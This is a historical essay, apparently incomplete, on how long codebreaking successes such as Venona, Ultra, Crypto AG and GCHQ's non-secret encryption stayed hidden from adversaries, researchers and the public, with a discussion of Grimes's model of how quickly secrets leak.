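# What declassified codebreaking can tell us about how often breakthroughs stay secret

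## Secret codebreaking and the problem of judging it from disclosed cases

Cryptanalysis is the study and practice of breaking codes and ciphers without the key. A code replaces words or phrases with other symbols, usually groups of letters or digits from a codebook. A cipher changes the message's individual symbols using a rule and a key shared by sender and receiver. Governments practise cryptanalysis mostly as part of signals intelligence, the wider work of intercepting communications and other electronic signals to gain intelligence. An agency that cannot read an army's radio messages can still learn who is talking to whom, how often and from where. Reading the messages is usually much more useful, and states guard that ability closely.

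Codebreakers keep their successes secret because a target that discovers its messages are being read can change its cipher, forcing them to start again. In October 1948, US Army intelligence found that the Soviet Union had changed its codes and ciphers across the board. According to the National Security Archive (2008), a private research institute that obtained an internal history of American codebreaking, almost thirty years passed before the Americans could solve high-level Soviet ciphers again. In the summer of 1951, North Korea, whose ciphers the Americans had read with some success, switched to an unbreakable system. For the rest of the Korean War, the Americans had to rely on low-level voice intercepts and traffic patterns. Leaks did not necessarily cause either change, and the Americans themselves disagreed about the Soviet case, but both examples show how much access codebreakers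 can lose when a target changes its ciphers.

Historians therefore learn of a codebreaking success only when something reveals it. Governments release files, participants write memoirs, and insiders leak secrets. An army may capture the records, as an American team did in April 1945 when it found Russian code material at a German Foreign Office codebreaking centre in a Saxon castle. Specialists can sometimes work out from a device or signal what its makers were able to do (technical forensics), or someone without access to the secret may reach the same result (independent rediscovery). Codebreakers also learn about one another's work by breaking codes. In *Venona*, a volume edited for two American intelligence agencies, Benson and Warner (1996) describe how US Army analysts learned from a Japanese General Staff message they read in early 1943 that the Finns had made progress on Soviet military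 ciphers.

Every case a historian can cite was disclosed by some such route, so conclusions drawn from these cases are open to survivorship bias, the error of treating cases that passed a filter as if they stood for all cases. In the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald studied damage to bombers that had returned from missions. He reasoned that the places with few holes needed the armour, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Codebreaking secrets that never came out are missing from history books in the same way. Nobody can count them, so any estimate of how often breakthroughs stay hidden is unreliable. Estimates of how long they stay hidden are also unreliable, because the longest-kept secrets may still be secret (statisticians call this right truncation).

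### Three audiences

Calling an advance "hidden" also requires specifying whom it was hidden from. The disclosure lag is the time between an advance and when a given audience learned of it, so one advance can have several lags, one for each audience.

The adversary has the strongest motive to find out, because its messages are being read, and the source remains useful only while the adversary doesn't know about it. Outside researchers work on the same subject without access to the secret, such as university mathematicians when the secret is a method, or historians of espionage when it is a set of decrypted telegrams. They may repeat the work or keep building on a false account. The public usually learns last, often only when a government decides to tell it. When a writer reports that something "stayed secret for fifty years", the figure is normally how long the public took to find out, and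 the writer doesn't say how long the adversary and outside researchers took.

### Venona

The American reading of Soviet intelligence telegrams, for which Venona was the last of several codewords, shows how much these lags can differ. On 1 February 1943 the US Army's codebreaking centre at Arlington Hall, in Virginia, began a small programme to examine the enciphered telegrams that Soviet missions sent over commercial lines. Soviet clerks first turned each message into four-digit groups from a codebook, then added to those groups, digit by digit, random digits from a "one-time pad", a book of key pages. Only the receiver had the other copy of the pad. The system is unbreakable if nobody uses a page twice. But for a few months in early 1942 the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages and bound them into separate pads. (The KGB was the Soviet security service,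 which had other names at the time.)

An example with invented digits shows why that mattered. A clerk encodes a word as 2731, the pad supplies 8456, and adding them without carrying gives 0187. In another office, a clerk encodes a different word as 5120, uses the same 8456 from the duplicate page, and sends 3576. An analyst who suspects that both messages used the same pad digits subtracts the second from the first without borrowing and gets 7611, which is also 2731 minus 5120. The pad cancels, leaving only the difference between the two code groups, so an analyst who correctly guesses one can calculate the other.

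Finding the matches took years. Richard Hallock, an Army lieutenant, produced the first evidence of duplicate pages in the autumn of 1943, and late in 1944 his colleagues worked out how to find them in KGB traffic. The codebook still had to be rebuilt, and Meredith Gardner, a linguist, did most of that work. In late 1946 he solved the table that Soviet clerks used to spell out English names. Benson (1995), in an internal history for the National Security Agency (NSA), the successor to the Army's codebreakers, reports that on 20 December 1946 Gardner broke a 1944 message listing scientists at work on the atomic bomb. That date is a reasonable starting point for measuring how long the breakthrough stayed secret.

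William Weisband, a Soviet agent working as a Russian linguist at Arlington Hall, watched over Gardner's shoulder as he filled in the worksheet. It is less clear how soon Weisband's Soviet superiors understood what he had seen. Hatch (2022), writing as the NSA's historian in *VENONA*, holds that the Soviets knew "almost from the start". Benson and Warner are more careful, saying that Weisband's earliest reports were probably sketchy and that by 1947 he *could* have reported that the Americans were reading KGB messages.

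The direct evidence is thin. Weisband never confessed, and the government never tried him for espionage. For the years after 1942, Benson had little beyond inference and the recollections of a KGB defector, whose description fitted Weisband so well that Benson wondered whether it was too perfect. *William Weisband*, a page on the history website Spartacus Educational, quotes a Soviet memorandum of February 1948 according to which he had supplied documents on American work against Soviet ciphers for a year. If the memorandum is genuine, the first deliveries would have come within a few months of Gardner's break. But the quotation includes "the Venona project", and that codeword did not appear on the translations until 1961, so someone at least annotated the text later. The documents may have concerned other Soviet cipher systems.

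The cipher changes of 1948 do not settle the date either. Gonzalez (2020) connects them with Weisband, and senior men at Arlington Hall also suspected a spy. But a US Navy study of October 1948 found no clear evidence of a leak and judged the changes reasonable security measures. Duplicate pad pages also turned up on one circuit as late as June 1948, which we would not expect if Soviet cryptographers had understood the flaw by then and recalled every faulty pad.

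The evidence about Kim Philby is firmer. Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, arrived in Washington as liaison officer in the autumn of 1949 and regularly received actual translations from then on. By various accounts, Moscow began in October 1949 to warn American agents who had dealt with the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs that they might have to flee through Mexico. The Soviets therefore learned of the breakthrough at most just under three years after it happened, and probably closer to one year after.

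The Americans took longer to discover that they had lost the secret, and they did so through Venona itself. A cover name in the telegrams led the FBI to a courier, Amadeo Sabatini, who pointed them to an aircraft worker named Jones Orin York. In April 1950, York identified Weisband as the man who had handled him for the Soviets in 1941 and 1942.

In July 1948 newspapers reported testimony by Elizabeth Bentley, a former Soviet courier, that a White House aide had warned the Soviets during the war that the Americans were about to break their code. Benson and Warner say that this was virtually all the public heard for almost thirty years. Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who had worked with Gardner, described the operation in a memoir in 1986. The official announcement came at CIA headquarters on 11 July 1995. Benson, in the NSA's account of the releases, counts forty-nine translations in the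 first batch.

| Audience | What it learned | When | Time since December 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet intelligence | That the Americans were reading KGB telegrams | Probably 1947, through Weisband | About a year or less |
| Soviet intelligence | The translations themselves | From autumn 1949, through Philby | Just under 3 years |
| Outside researchers | A participant's account | 1986 | About 40 years |
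| The public | Official confirmation and the first texts | July 1995 | 48½ years (49 by calendar year) |

Protecting access cannot explain most of that last figure, because by 1947 the Soviets had already sent virtually all the telegrams that the Americans would ever be able to read, and changing ciphers could not make those telegrams secure again. There were other reasons for keeping the files closed. History News Network's *Venona Ten Years Later* (2005) summarises a 1956 FBI memorandum on why the Bureau had not used the decrypts at the trial of the atomic spies Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. The Bureau feared helping the Russians to limit the damage to their networks, doubted that half-read messages full of cover names would survive in court, and wanted to stay out of the dispute between the parties over Communists in government. Benson and Warner suppose that in the Korean War years military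 leaders thought any cryptologic edge too valuable to give up, "even if it was already known to Moscow". After that, the secrecy seems to have continued out of habit. When Benson proposed in about 1981 to write the history of the programme, which had closed the year before, the official in charge told him the subject was too sensitive.

The end of the secrecy depended just as much on circumstance. History News Network credits the prodding of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who headed a commission on government secrecy, while Hatch credits appeals under the Freedom of Information Act, and both may be right. Either way, the date had more to do with American politics in the 1990s than with the codebreaking itself. If the senator had been less persistent or there had been fewer appeals, the public might have waited sixty years, or might still be waiting.

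### What stays hidden

Venona also shows that the parts of a secret can come out separately. One part is the insight or method that makes the break possible. Another is the fact that someone is using it successfully against a particular target. The third is the existence of the effort.

The central idea behind Venona was hardly a secret. Anyone who trusted the one-time pad knew that it was secure only if each pad was used once. The Americans hid the fact that the Soviets had broken this rule and that someone at Arlington Hall had noticed. They also kept secret the new statistical techniques that the analysts had to develop.

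The effort leaked before it had succeeded. In 1944 Philby told the KGB that British cryptanalysts had begun working on Soviet ciphers, and in the same year, possibly in the spring, the White House aide Lauchlin Currie apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. These warnings helped the Soviets little. Knowing that an adversary is trying to break a code does not reveal whether it has succeeded, or how. The only change that American analysts observed at about that time came on 1 May 1944, when KGB clerks adopted a new way of marking where on the pad a message began, which made the duplicate pages easier to find.

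Hatch estimates that the Americans exploited about 2,000 of some 8,000 KGB messages, and about 500 of some 7,000 from Soviet military intelligence. He thinks the Soviets probably never knew how many, because they could not retrieve the intercepted copies. Soviet officers who knew in 1950 that the Americans were reading their old telegrams still had to guess which agents the readable ones would expose.

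Hidden ideas and hidden uses of ideas can become public in different ways. An outsider can rediscover an idea by thinking about the same problem. Nobody could have rediscovered Venona that way, because it depended on intercepted telegrams and one printing error in wartime Russia, so news of it had to come from someone who knew. When a record mixes the two kinds of secret, a historian's estimate of how well secrets keep will therefore depend on which kind is counted.

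There are three competing views of what disclosed cases can show. The first is that they prove great breakthroughs can stay hidden for decades, so others may well be hidden now. The second is that important secrets seldom last that long against those who most want them, because they leak or outsiders rediscover them. The third is that the known cases cannot give a rate, because nobody knows the hidden share, the fraction of all secret advances still undisclosed at a given date.

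## The case that major breakthroughs can stay hidden for decades

The best example for this view is Ultra, the British and American reading of high-grade German ciphers in the Second World War. German forces enciphered much of their radio traffic on Enigma, a machine whose rotors changed the letter substitution at every keystroke. Polish cryptanalysts solved it first, and by 1937 they could for a time read three-quarters of all Enigma messages, according to *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret* (Deutsch, 1977). The Poles shared their methods with the French and the British, who expanded the work at Bletchley Park. An early wartime solution dates from 17 January 1940.

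British Heritage's *Top-Secret ULTRA* (2000) reports that 12,000 people were sworn to secrecy. Group Captain F. W. Winterbotham, one of the officers who had administered the oath, broke it with his memoir *The Ultra Secret*, published in 1974 after the government had somewhat relaxed its ban on mentioning the subject. The secret was then about 34 years old. Campbell recalls in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation* that the book took the public and professional historians completely by surprise.

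British officials had not expected the secret to last. On 31 July 1945 the Joint Intelligence Committee, the main government forum for intelligence, told the Chiefs of Staff that the existence of Ultra should "NEVER be disclosed". *Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) explains that GCHQ, as Bletchley Park's organisation was now called, wanted to protect its methods for use against future enemies. It also feared that Germans who heard of Ultra would claim they had not been fairly beaten. But captured German records were about to become available. A historian who compared them with British records would notice that Allied commanders had reacted faster than any agent's report could explain, and locking up the British files would not prevent that.

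Officials therefore decided to supply their own history. They told the official historians about Ultra, made them sign an agreement to disguise it, and set up a system for screening their drafts and the memoirs of ministers and generals. Aldrich describes the result as the last deception operation of the war. Churchill readily left Ultra out of his memoirs, but he wanted to print wartime telegrams. In June 1948 Sir Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, persuaded him over dinner to paraphrase them, because the exact wording of one message could have helped the Russians break others in the same cipher.

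### Cover stories in the historical record

Budiansky (2010), a historian of codebreaking, argues in *What's the Use of Cryptologic History?* that this policy produced "a downright fraudulent history", not just a gap in the record. Officers wrote thousands of deliberately misleading wartime documents, and nearly every important commander did the same in his memoirs. Hundreds of later books repeated the cover stories. Several Allied generals came to look like intuitive geniuses for anticipating German plans that they had in fact read. Historians could have asked what was in a missing file, but the files they had gave a plausible reason for each decision.

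What specialists wrote before 1974 supports him. Deutsch, who taught at the US Army War College, was astonished in retrospect by how little anyone had speculated about Western codebreaking. David Kahn's *The Codebreakers* (1967), a huge history of codebreaking, described the Enigma machine at length and credited the Soviets with breaking it by 1942, but it listed no Western success. Kahn came across the word "Ultra" but seems to have taken it for another name for Magic, the American reading of Japanese diplomatic messages. The Americans had disclosed Magic in 1946, in their public inquiry into Pearl Harbor. This dismayed officials in London, who felt sure that some historian would now ask about German ciphers.

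Budiansky's example from the Korean War involves no invented story. His earlier book, *Air Power*, relied on US Air Force studies to explain how the Americans won control of the air. According to those studies, the turning point came when the Air Force rushed fifty new F-86 fighters to Korea. American pilots went on to claim 13 Soviet-built MiG-15s for every F-86 lost, and the studies credited the aircraft.

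He later read the NSA's internal history of its Cold War work, which the National Security Archive had obtained, and found a cause that the Air Force studies had left out. In the spring of 1951 American units began to intercept the radio instructions that Soviet ground controllers gave to pilots. Other units were picking up Chinese and Korean air-defence messages. In September 1951 the Americans combined these intercepts at one site and passed the results to their own controllers, who warned and directed the F-86 pilots in flight. The pilots now had word of enemy aircraft well beyond the range of American radar. An official involved wrote at the time that the F-86's lopsided success dated "almost from the day of the inception" of this service.

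So an author who had already written a book on wartime codebreaking missed the part signals intelligence played in Korea, because a better aircraft seemed a sufficient explanation. John Boyd, an Air Force fighter pilot and theorist, also built on the same figure. He used a ratio of about 11 to 1 to illustrate his theory that the side that observes and decides faster wins, and he pointed to the F-86's bubble canopy and hydraulic controls.

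It is less clear how much of the kill ratio the intercepts explain. Budiansky relies on a censored history, whose underlying documents he could not see, and on an official with an interest in the service's reputation. The ratio itself is also doubtful. *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* (From Balloons to Drones) argues that it was inflated, and that lowering it removes most of what Boyd was trying to explain. Still, it seems safe to say that for about half a century historians left out an important cause. Johnson (2001), who had written the NSA's internal history, judged in *Opening the Door a Crack* that the declassification of Korean War codebreaking was still at an early stage.

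### Crypto AG

The secret behind Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, lasted longer than Ultra. In 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, reportedly reached a "gentlemen's understanding" with the American cryptanalyst William Friedman that he would sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. The National Security Archive (2020) has traced this understanding in Friedman's papers. Most of what outsiders know of the later arrangement comes from Miller's (2020) Washington Post investigation, *The intelligence coup of the century*, which reported that the CIA read the encrypted communications of allies and adversaries for decades.

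The change from mechanical to electronic machines in the 1960s gave the Americans a chance to do more than restrict sales. The electronic machines generated a long stream of random-looking characters and combined it with the message, much as Soviet clerks added digits from a pad. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, saw that a clever designer could build a circuit whose output looked endless and random but repeated after a fairly short interval. An analyst could exploit that repetition much as the Americans had exploited the duplicate pad pages in Venona. In 1967 Crypto AG brought out its first all-electronic model, the H-460, whose inner workings the NSA had designed.

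The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, then bought the company for about $5.75 million. In *Operation RUBICON*, Reuvers and Simons (2020) write that the company was sold on 4 June 1970 and that half the shares were transferred to the CIA on 12 June. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the owners behind shell companies, and only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement. According to Miller, at times roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from the company's machines. The Germans sold their stake in 1993 to the CIA, which ran the operation until 2018.

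Its managers planned for the possibility of discovery. Rigged algorithms had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests", and any weakness found in them had to be plausible as a human error. When Argentina concluded in 1982 that its machines had compromised its communications in the Falklands War, the company sent its scientific adviser, a mathematician who was working for the CIA and the BND. He told the Argentines that the NSA had probably cracked an old speech scrambler, and they kept buying. That same year, a CIA officer spent several days removing incriminating papers from Hagelin's office, while visitors were told he was a historian.

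Miller and the German broadcaster ZDF published the story on 11 February 2020, nearly fifty years after the purchase. They had obtained a CIA history completed in 2004 and a German oral history from 2008, and neither American nor German officials disputed that the documents were real. A Swiss parliamentary committee investigated and confirmed in November 2020 that the CIA history was authentic. *Electrospaces*, a website on signals intelligence, published a translation of the summary of the committee's report as *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020).

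The committee also found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG. Only the service's successive heads and at most two other employees knew, and no defence minister heard of it until 2019. In 1994 and 1995 the Swiss federal police tried to establish who owned the company and had to give up. Their failure is perhaps the best single piece of evidence in the affair that great secrets can last, because they had powers of investigation and a specific suspicion, and a few officials in their own government already knew the answer.

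### From unnoticed gaps to hidden breakthroughs

In 1970, a well-read historian of the war could explain its main events from official histories, memoirs and captured German records, even though a large part of the story was missing. Cover stories filled the gap, so the record would have seemed complete to the historian whether or not Ultra had existed. The argument is that a well-read person today who sees no gap in the record is in a similar position, so the impression that nothing is missing is weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

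Probability theory makes the word "weak" more exact. By Bayes's rule, the odds that a major secret exists, once we have looked and seen no gap, are

odds after = odds before × P(no visible gap | secret) ÷ P(no visible gap | no secret).

Suppose, using invented figures, that eight in ten major secrets leave no gap that outsiders notice, and that outsiders never see a gap where there is no secret. Seeing no gap then multiplies the odds of a secret by 0.8, so someone who began by thinking a secret as likely as not would end at 44 per cent. If only one secret in ten went unnoticed, the same observation would bring that person down to 9 per cent. The size of the drop depends on how often secrets leave signs, and defenders of this view cite Ultra and Crypto AG as evidence that signs are rare or easy to miss. Even if they are right, the argument only removes a reason to be confident that there is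 no secret, because seeing no gap does not make a secret more likely in either calculation.

### Unknown or merely unconfirmed

Ultra did leave signs. Donald McLachlan had to cut every reference to it from *Room 39*, his 1968 book on naval intelligence, and the publisher printed asterisks in place of the deletions. Other books briefly mentioned a "Most Secret Source" without explaining it. As early as 1951, the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield warned that governments like to give historians "the key to all the drawers but one" and to suggest that the last drawer holds nothing important. Aldrich thinks Butterfield probably knew about Ultra. The naval historians Stephen Roskill and Arthur Marder knew how far secrecy was distorting their work, complained about it, and complied. The claim that informed people saw no gap is therefore too strong, because some of the best informed knew exactly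 what was missing.

Two books had also revealed much of the secret. Władysław Kozaczuk described the Polish work on Enigma in a book published in Warsaw in 1967. In 1973 Gustave Bertrand, who had worked with the Poles as a French intelligence officer, published *Enigma ou la plus grande énigme de la guerre 1939–1945*. Deutsch considered Bertrand much more reliable on how the cipher was broken and thought he had left Winterbotham little to reveal. Bertrand said little, however, about the years after the fall of France in 1940. Before any English-speaking historian wrote about the breaking of Enigma, someone who could read Polish or French might have learned of it.

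Defenders of the view reply that a hint reveals very little if nobody recognises it. Deutsch reports that earlier claims about Enigma, mostly in French and German publications, usually appeared alongside other sensational stories of doubtful authenticity, so readers discounted them all. Campbell adds that some published hints made sense only in retrospect. The reply is mostly convincing for Ultra, since neither book attracted much attention in Britain or America.

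The hints did affect people who already knew the secret, however. By the early 1970s British officials had concluded that others would soon uncover Ultra. Polish and French authors had begun to discuss it, and the journalist Anthony Cave Brown, whose *Bodyguard of Lies* appeared in 1975, had probably worked it out before Winterbotham published. Some officials also wanted a success to offset the damage Kim Philby had done to the reputation of British intelligence. Secrecy had become less useful too. After the war, the British and Americans had kept reading the messages of several poorer countries that still used Enigma and similar machines, but by the 1970s those machines were wearing out. So even if Winterbotham had not published, the secret might have lasted only another year or so.

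The reply is weaker for Crypto AG, because people did recognise the hints. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Buehler, who knew nothing of the rigging. After his release he told Swiss reporters of his suspicions, and in 1994 he appeared on Swiss television alongside an engineer the company had fired after he repaired Syria's machines. The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that NSA officials had met Crypto executives in the 1970s. At least six governments cancelled or suspended their contracts. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company, because they suspected its ties to the West from the start.

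The company denied everything. In a statement quoted in *Balto Sun Followup* (1995), a post to a cryptography mailing list, it dismissed the allegations as "old hearsay" that went back 25 years or more. If the rumours did go back that far, they were about as old as the CIA's ownership. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines* (2008), remembered reading the story in European newspapers about ten years earlier. When the Post published its investigation, he commented in Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) that it was "not new news". One of his readers replied that people had known about the backdoors, but he thought the ownership by the CIA and the BND was new. That distinction seems right, so the affair has no single date of disclosure.

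| What became public | How | Counted from | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish cryptanalysts had solved Enigma | Kozaczuk's book in Polish, 1967 | 1937 at the latest | 30 years or more |
| How the Poles and French worked on it | Bertrand's book in French, 1973 | 1937 at the latest | 36 years or more |
| The British and Americans had used it throughout the war | Winterbotham's book, 1974 | January 1940 | 34 years |
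| Crypto AG's machines were rigged (alleged) | Swiss television, 1994 | The H-460, 1967 | 27 years |
| The CIA and BND had owned the company | The Washington Post and ZDF, 2020 | June 1970 | Almost 50 years |

One reasonable way to choose among such dates is to use the point when each audience began to act differently. Historians started to rewrite the history of the war after 1974, so for them the disclosure of Ultra dates from then, even if a reader in Warsaw could have known earlier. Several of Crypto AG's customers stopped buying in the 1990s, so for them the rigging was effectively no longer secret. Iran is harder to place because it resumed its purchases almost immediately, even though it had suspected its machines since 1986 and had held Buehler for nine months. An allegation that the company could still deny was apparently not enough to make Iran stop.

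On this test, Ultra stayed hidden from historians for more than three decades, and Crypto AG's owners stayed hidden from the public for almost five. Either case is enough to show that major secrets can last, but the two don't show that most kinds of secret can. The British government also tried to suppress the history of the Special Operations Executive, its wartime sabotage organisation, and failed almost at once. Aldrich points out that sabotage is noisy and depends on many foreign helpers, whereas collecting intelligence is largely passive.

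Not all codebreaking secrets last. Ultra and Crypto AG became famous partly because they stayed hidden so long, so people looking for examples of lasting secrecy choose them. Magic was an achievement comparable to Ultra in the same war, but it can't serve as such an example because the Americans disclosed it within about a year of Japan's surrender.

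## The case that important secrets leak or are found again

Ultra and Crypto AG were secrets about what particular agencies were doing. Ideas are better examples for people who doubt that great secrets last, because outsiders can rediscover an idea. People doing secret work were the first to have two of the most important ideas in modern cryptography, but in both cases university researchers published the same idea long before the insiders admitted to having it.

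### Public-key cryptography

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in cipher first had to share a secret key, usually by courier. A network of 1,000 people would need 499,500 keys for every pair to have its own. Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret in advance. The receiver creates two related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

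The best-known method is RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977. It relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Suppose the receiver secretly chooses the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. Finding the private exponent, 7, requires knowing the primes, because 3 × 7 must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. Anyone can factor 33, but nobody has published a practical way to factor the product of two well-chosen 300-digit primes.

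A year earlier Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, had published the general idea and a way for two people to agree on a key over a line that others can hear. Suppose both use the public prime 23 and base 5. One secretly picks 7, divides 5⁷ by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The other secretly picks 3 and sends 10, calculated the same way. The first then raises 10 to the power of 7, and the second raises 17 to the power of 3. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 14, which is their shared key. If the numbers are large enough, an eavesdropper who hears everything they send has no feasible way to find the key.

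Three GCHQ employees had discovered public-key cryptography first. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) says that James Ellis was inspired by an unknown researcher at Bell Telephone's laboratories, who suggested during the Second World War that the receiver of a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver, who knows the noise, could subtract it. Ellis saw that if the receiver takes part in the encryption, the sender may not need a secret key. In January 1970 he wrote a report arguing that this was possible in principle, but he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks found one, a variant of RSA, in November 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a method closely related to Diffie and Hellman's key exchange.

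GCHQ kept its work on what it called "non-secret encryption" secret, but gained little from the head start. In December 1977, when RSA was already public, Ellis wrote that the technique had reached the stage where people were considering applications. He added that many colleagues were worried about spoofing, where an enemy sends a message in someone else's name. Outside GCHQ, Diffie and Hellman had already addressed that problem by proposing digital signatures, which let a receiver check who sent a message. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* also credits the two men with introducing that idea.

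GCHQ made its claim to parallel invention in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* describes six papers, written between 1970 and 1987, and reports that Diffie accepted the claim. More of the record had come out by March 2016, when Baker (2016), in *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto*, pointed a mailing list to two of Ellis's research reports, one on digital and one on analogue encryption. The public waited 27 years, until 1997, for the history, but could read about the idea itself from 1976.

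### Differential cryptanalysis

The other example concerns the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed with advice from the NSA and that the US government adopted in 1977. DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes in some bits of the key and passes the result through eight lookup tables, called S-boxes. IBM published the tables but not its reasons for choosing the entries, and critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them.

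Differential cryptanalysis recovers a key from pairs of messages. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt many pairs that differ in the same chosen bits, and tracks how the difference changes. For example, the inputs 1011 and 0110 differ in the first, second and fourth places. Mixing in the key bits 0101 turns them into 1110 and 0011, which differ in the same three places. The key cancels out of the difference, much as the duplicate pad pages did in Venona. The S-boxes do change the difference, but they produce some new differences more often than others.

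The attacker follows the most likely changes from round to round to predict a difference that should appear just before the last round more often than it would by chance. The attacker then tries each possible value for part of the last round's key, uses it to undo that round for all the pairs, and keeps the value that produces the predicted difference most often.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published the method in 1990. It easily broke several other ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. Their attack on all sixteen rounds needed about 140 trillion chosen messages, which made it impractical. They also found that small changes to the S-boxes would have made DES much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had been on IBM's design team, explained that the team had known about the attack in 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM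 kept its design criteria confidential because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

| Advance | Secret work | Outside publication | Insiders' confirmation | Outsiders' lag | Public's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 1997 | 6 years | 27 years |
| A practical method based on factoring | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 1997 | 4 years | 24 years |
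| Key exchange, or something close to it | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 1997 | 2 years | 23 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 at the latest | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 1994 | 16 years | 20 years |

The lags are differences between calendar years, and the public lags end in the year insiders confirmed that they had been first. The last row is a minimum. Steven Levy's history *Crypto* (2001) reports that the NSA already knew of the technique when IBM found it independently, which would make IBM one of the rediscoverers. Sixteen years is also a long time for outsiders to lack a basic tool of their field. During that time, cryptographers who didn't know the technique designed and published ciphers that it would break.

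### Multiple discovery

Defenders of this view can say these cases are to be expected. The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. With Elinor Barber he had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and the rest three or more. He thought many discoveries that appear to have been made once were also made, or nearly made, by someone else. A scientist who reads that a rival has solved a problem usually drops it, and historians never learn how close he was. Others, like the physicist Henry Cavendish, left results in notebooks that became known only after someone else had found the same thing. Scientists also rush to publish, which would make little sense if they did not expect competition.

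Merton argued that discoveries grow out of knowledge and problems that many people share. Public-key cryptography fits this explanation well. Cocks and the three inventors of RSA all used number theory that had been in textbooks for generations, and the spread of computer networks made key distribution a more pressing problem for everyone.

The argument from multiple discovery applies less well where insiders have something that outsiders lack, such as intercepted messages or the largest computers. Merton's list of 264 multiples also cannot show how common multiples are without a matching count of single discoveries. If every single discovery is treated as a multiple that was cut short, the claim that multiples are the norm becomes almost impossible to refute. The argument still supports a more modest expectation that an idea will not stay hidden long if many capable outsiders are working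 on the same problem with the same tools.

### How fast secrets leak

The argument that secret operations leak depends on people talking. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to calculate how quickly they do. He wanted to show that conspiracies such as a faked moon landing would need too many people to stay silent, but his formula applies to any shared secret.

Suppose that each of N people who know a secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident, whatever the others do. The chance that they all keep it for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does not is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes used that figure as the yearly rate in a Poisson process, the standard model for rare and independent events. The chance L that the secret is out after t years is then

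L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

He estimated p from three American scandals: PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance programme that the contractor Edward Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic science. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the scandal came to light, and solved for p.

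| Scandal | People counted | Years to exposure | p, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used only the lowest figure, 4.09 in a million, to favour the secret-keepers. For a secret held by 10,000 people for 29 years, roughly the scale of Ultra between the end of the war and Winterbotham's book, the chance that somebody exposes it in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^10,000, or about 4 per cent. Over 29 years, the chance of exposure is L = 1 − exp(−29 × 0.0401), or about 69 per cent, so even on this model nearly one such secret in three would survive.

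Small groups keep secrets far better. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, calculated that the formula gives a group of 100 people only a 4 per cent chance of exposure in a century. If 100 people at GCHQ knew about non-secret encryption, the chance of a leak in 27 years was about 1 per cent, but outsiders found the idea for themselves in six years. Leaks therefore mainly threaten operations that need many people, while rediscovery threatens ideas, however few people know them.

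The formula gives odd results for very large groups because the yearly rate cannot exceed 1, however many people know the secret. L therefore cannot pass 63 per cent in the first year or 95 per cent in the first three. This is why Grimes's largest imagined conspiracies, of 400,000 people or more, all fail after three to four years. The limit has a negligible effect for groups of Ultra's size.

The original paper also contained an error, which a reader spotted within three days. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, noticed that Grimes had put a changing number of people into a formula that assumes a constant one. Where the participants gradually died, his curves for the chance of exposure rose and then fell, as if a secret that had come out could become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the product of time and rate with the sum of the rate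 over time, written as an integral:

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds).

With a constant N, this reduces to the earlier formula, so the result is still 69 per cent. The correction matters for a secret like Ultra, which needed no new recruits after the war. If its 10,000 keepers had been 25 on average at the start, about nine in ten would still have been alive 29 years later at the death rates Grimes used. The result would fall only to about 68 per cent.

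### Objections to the leak model

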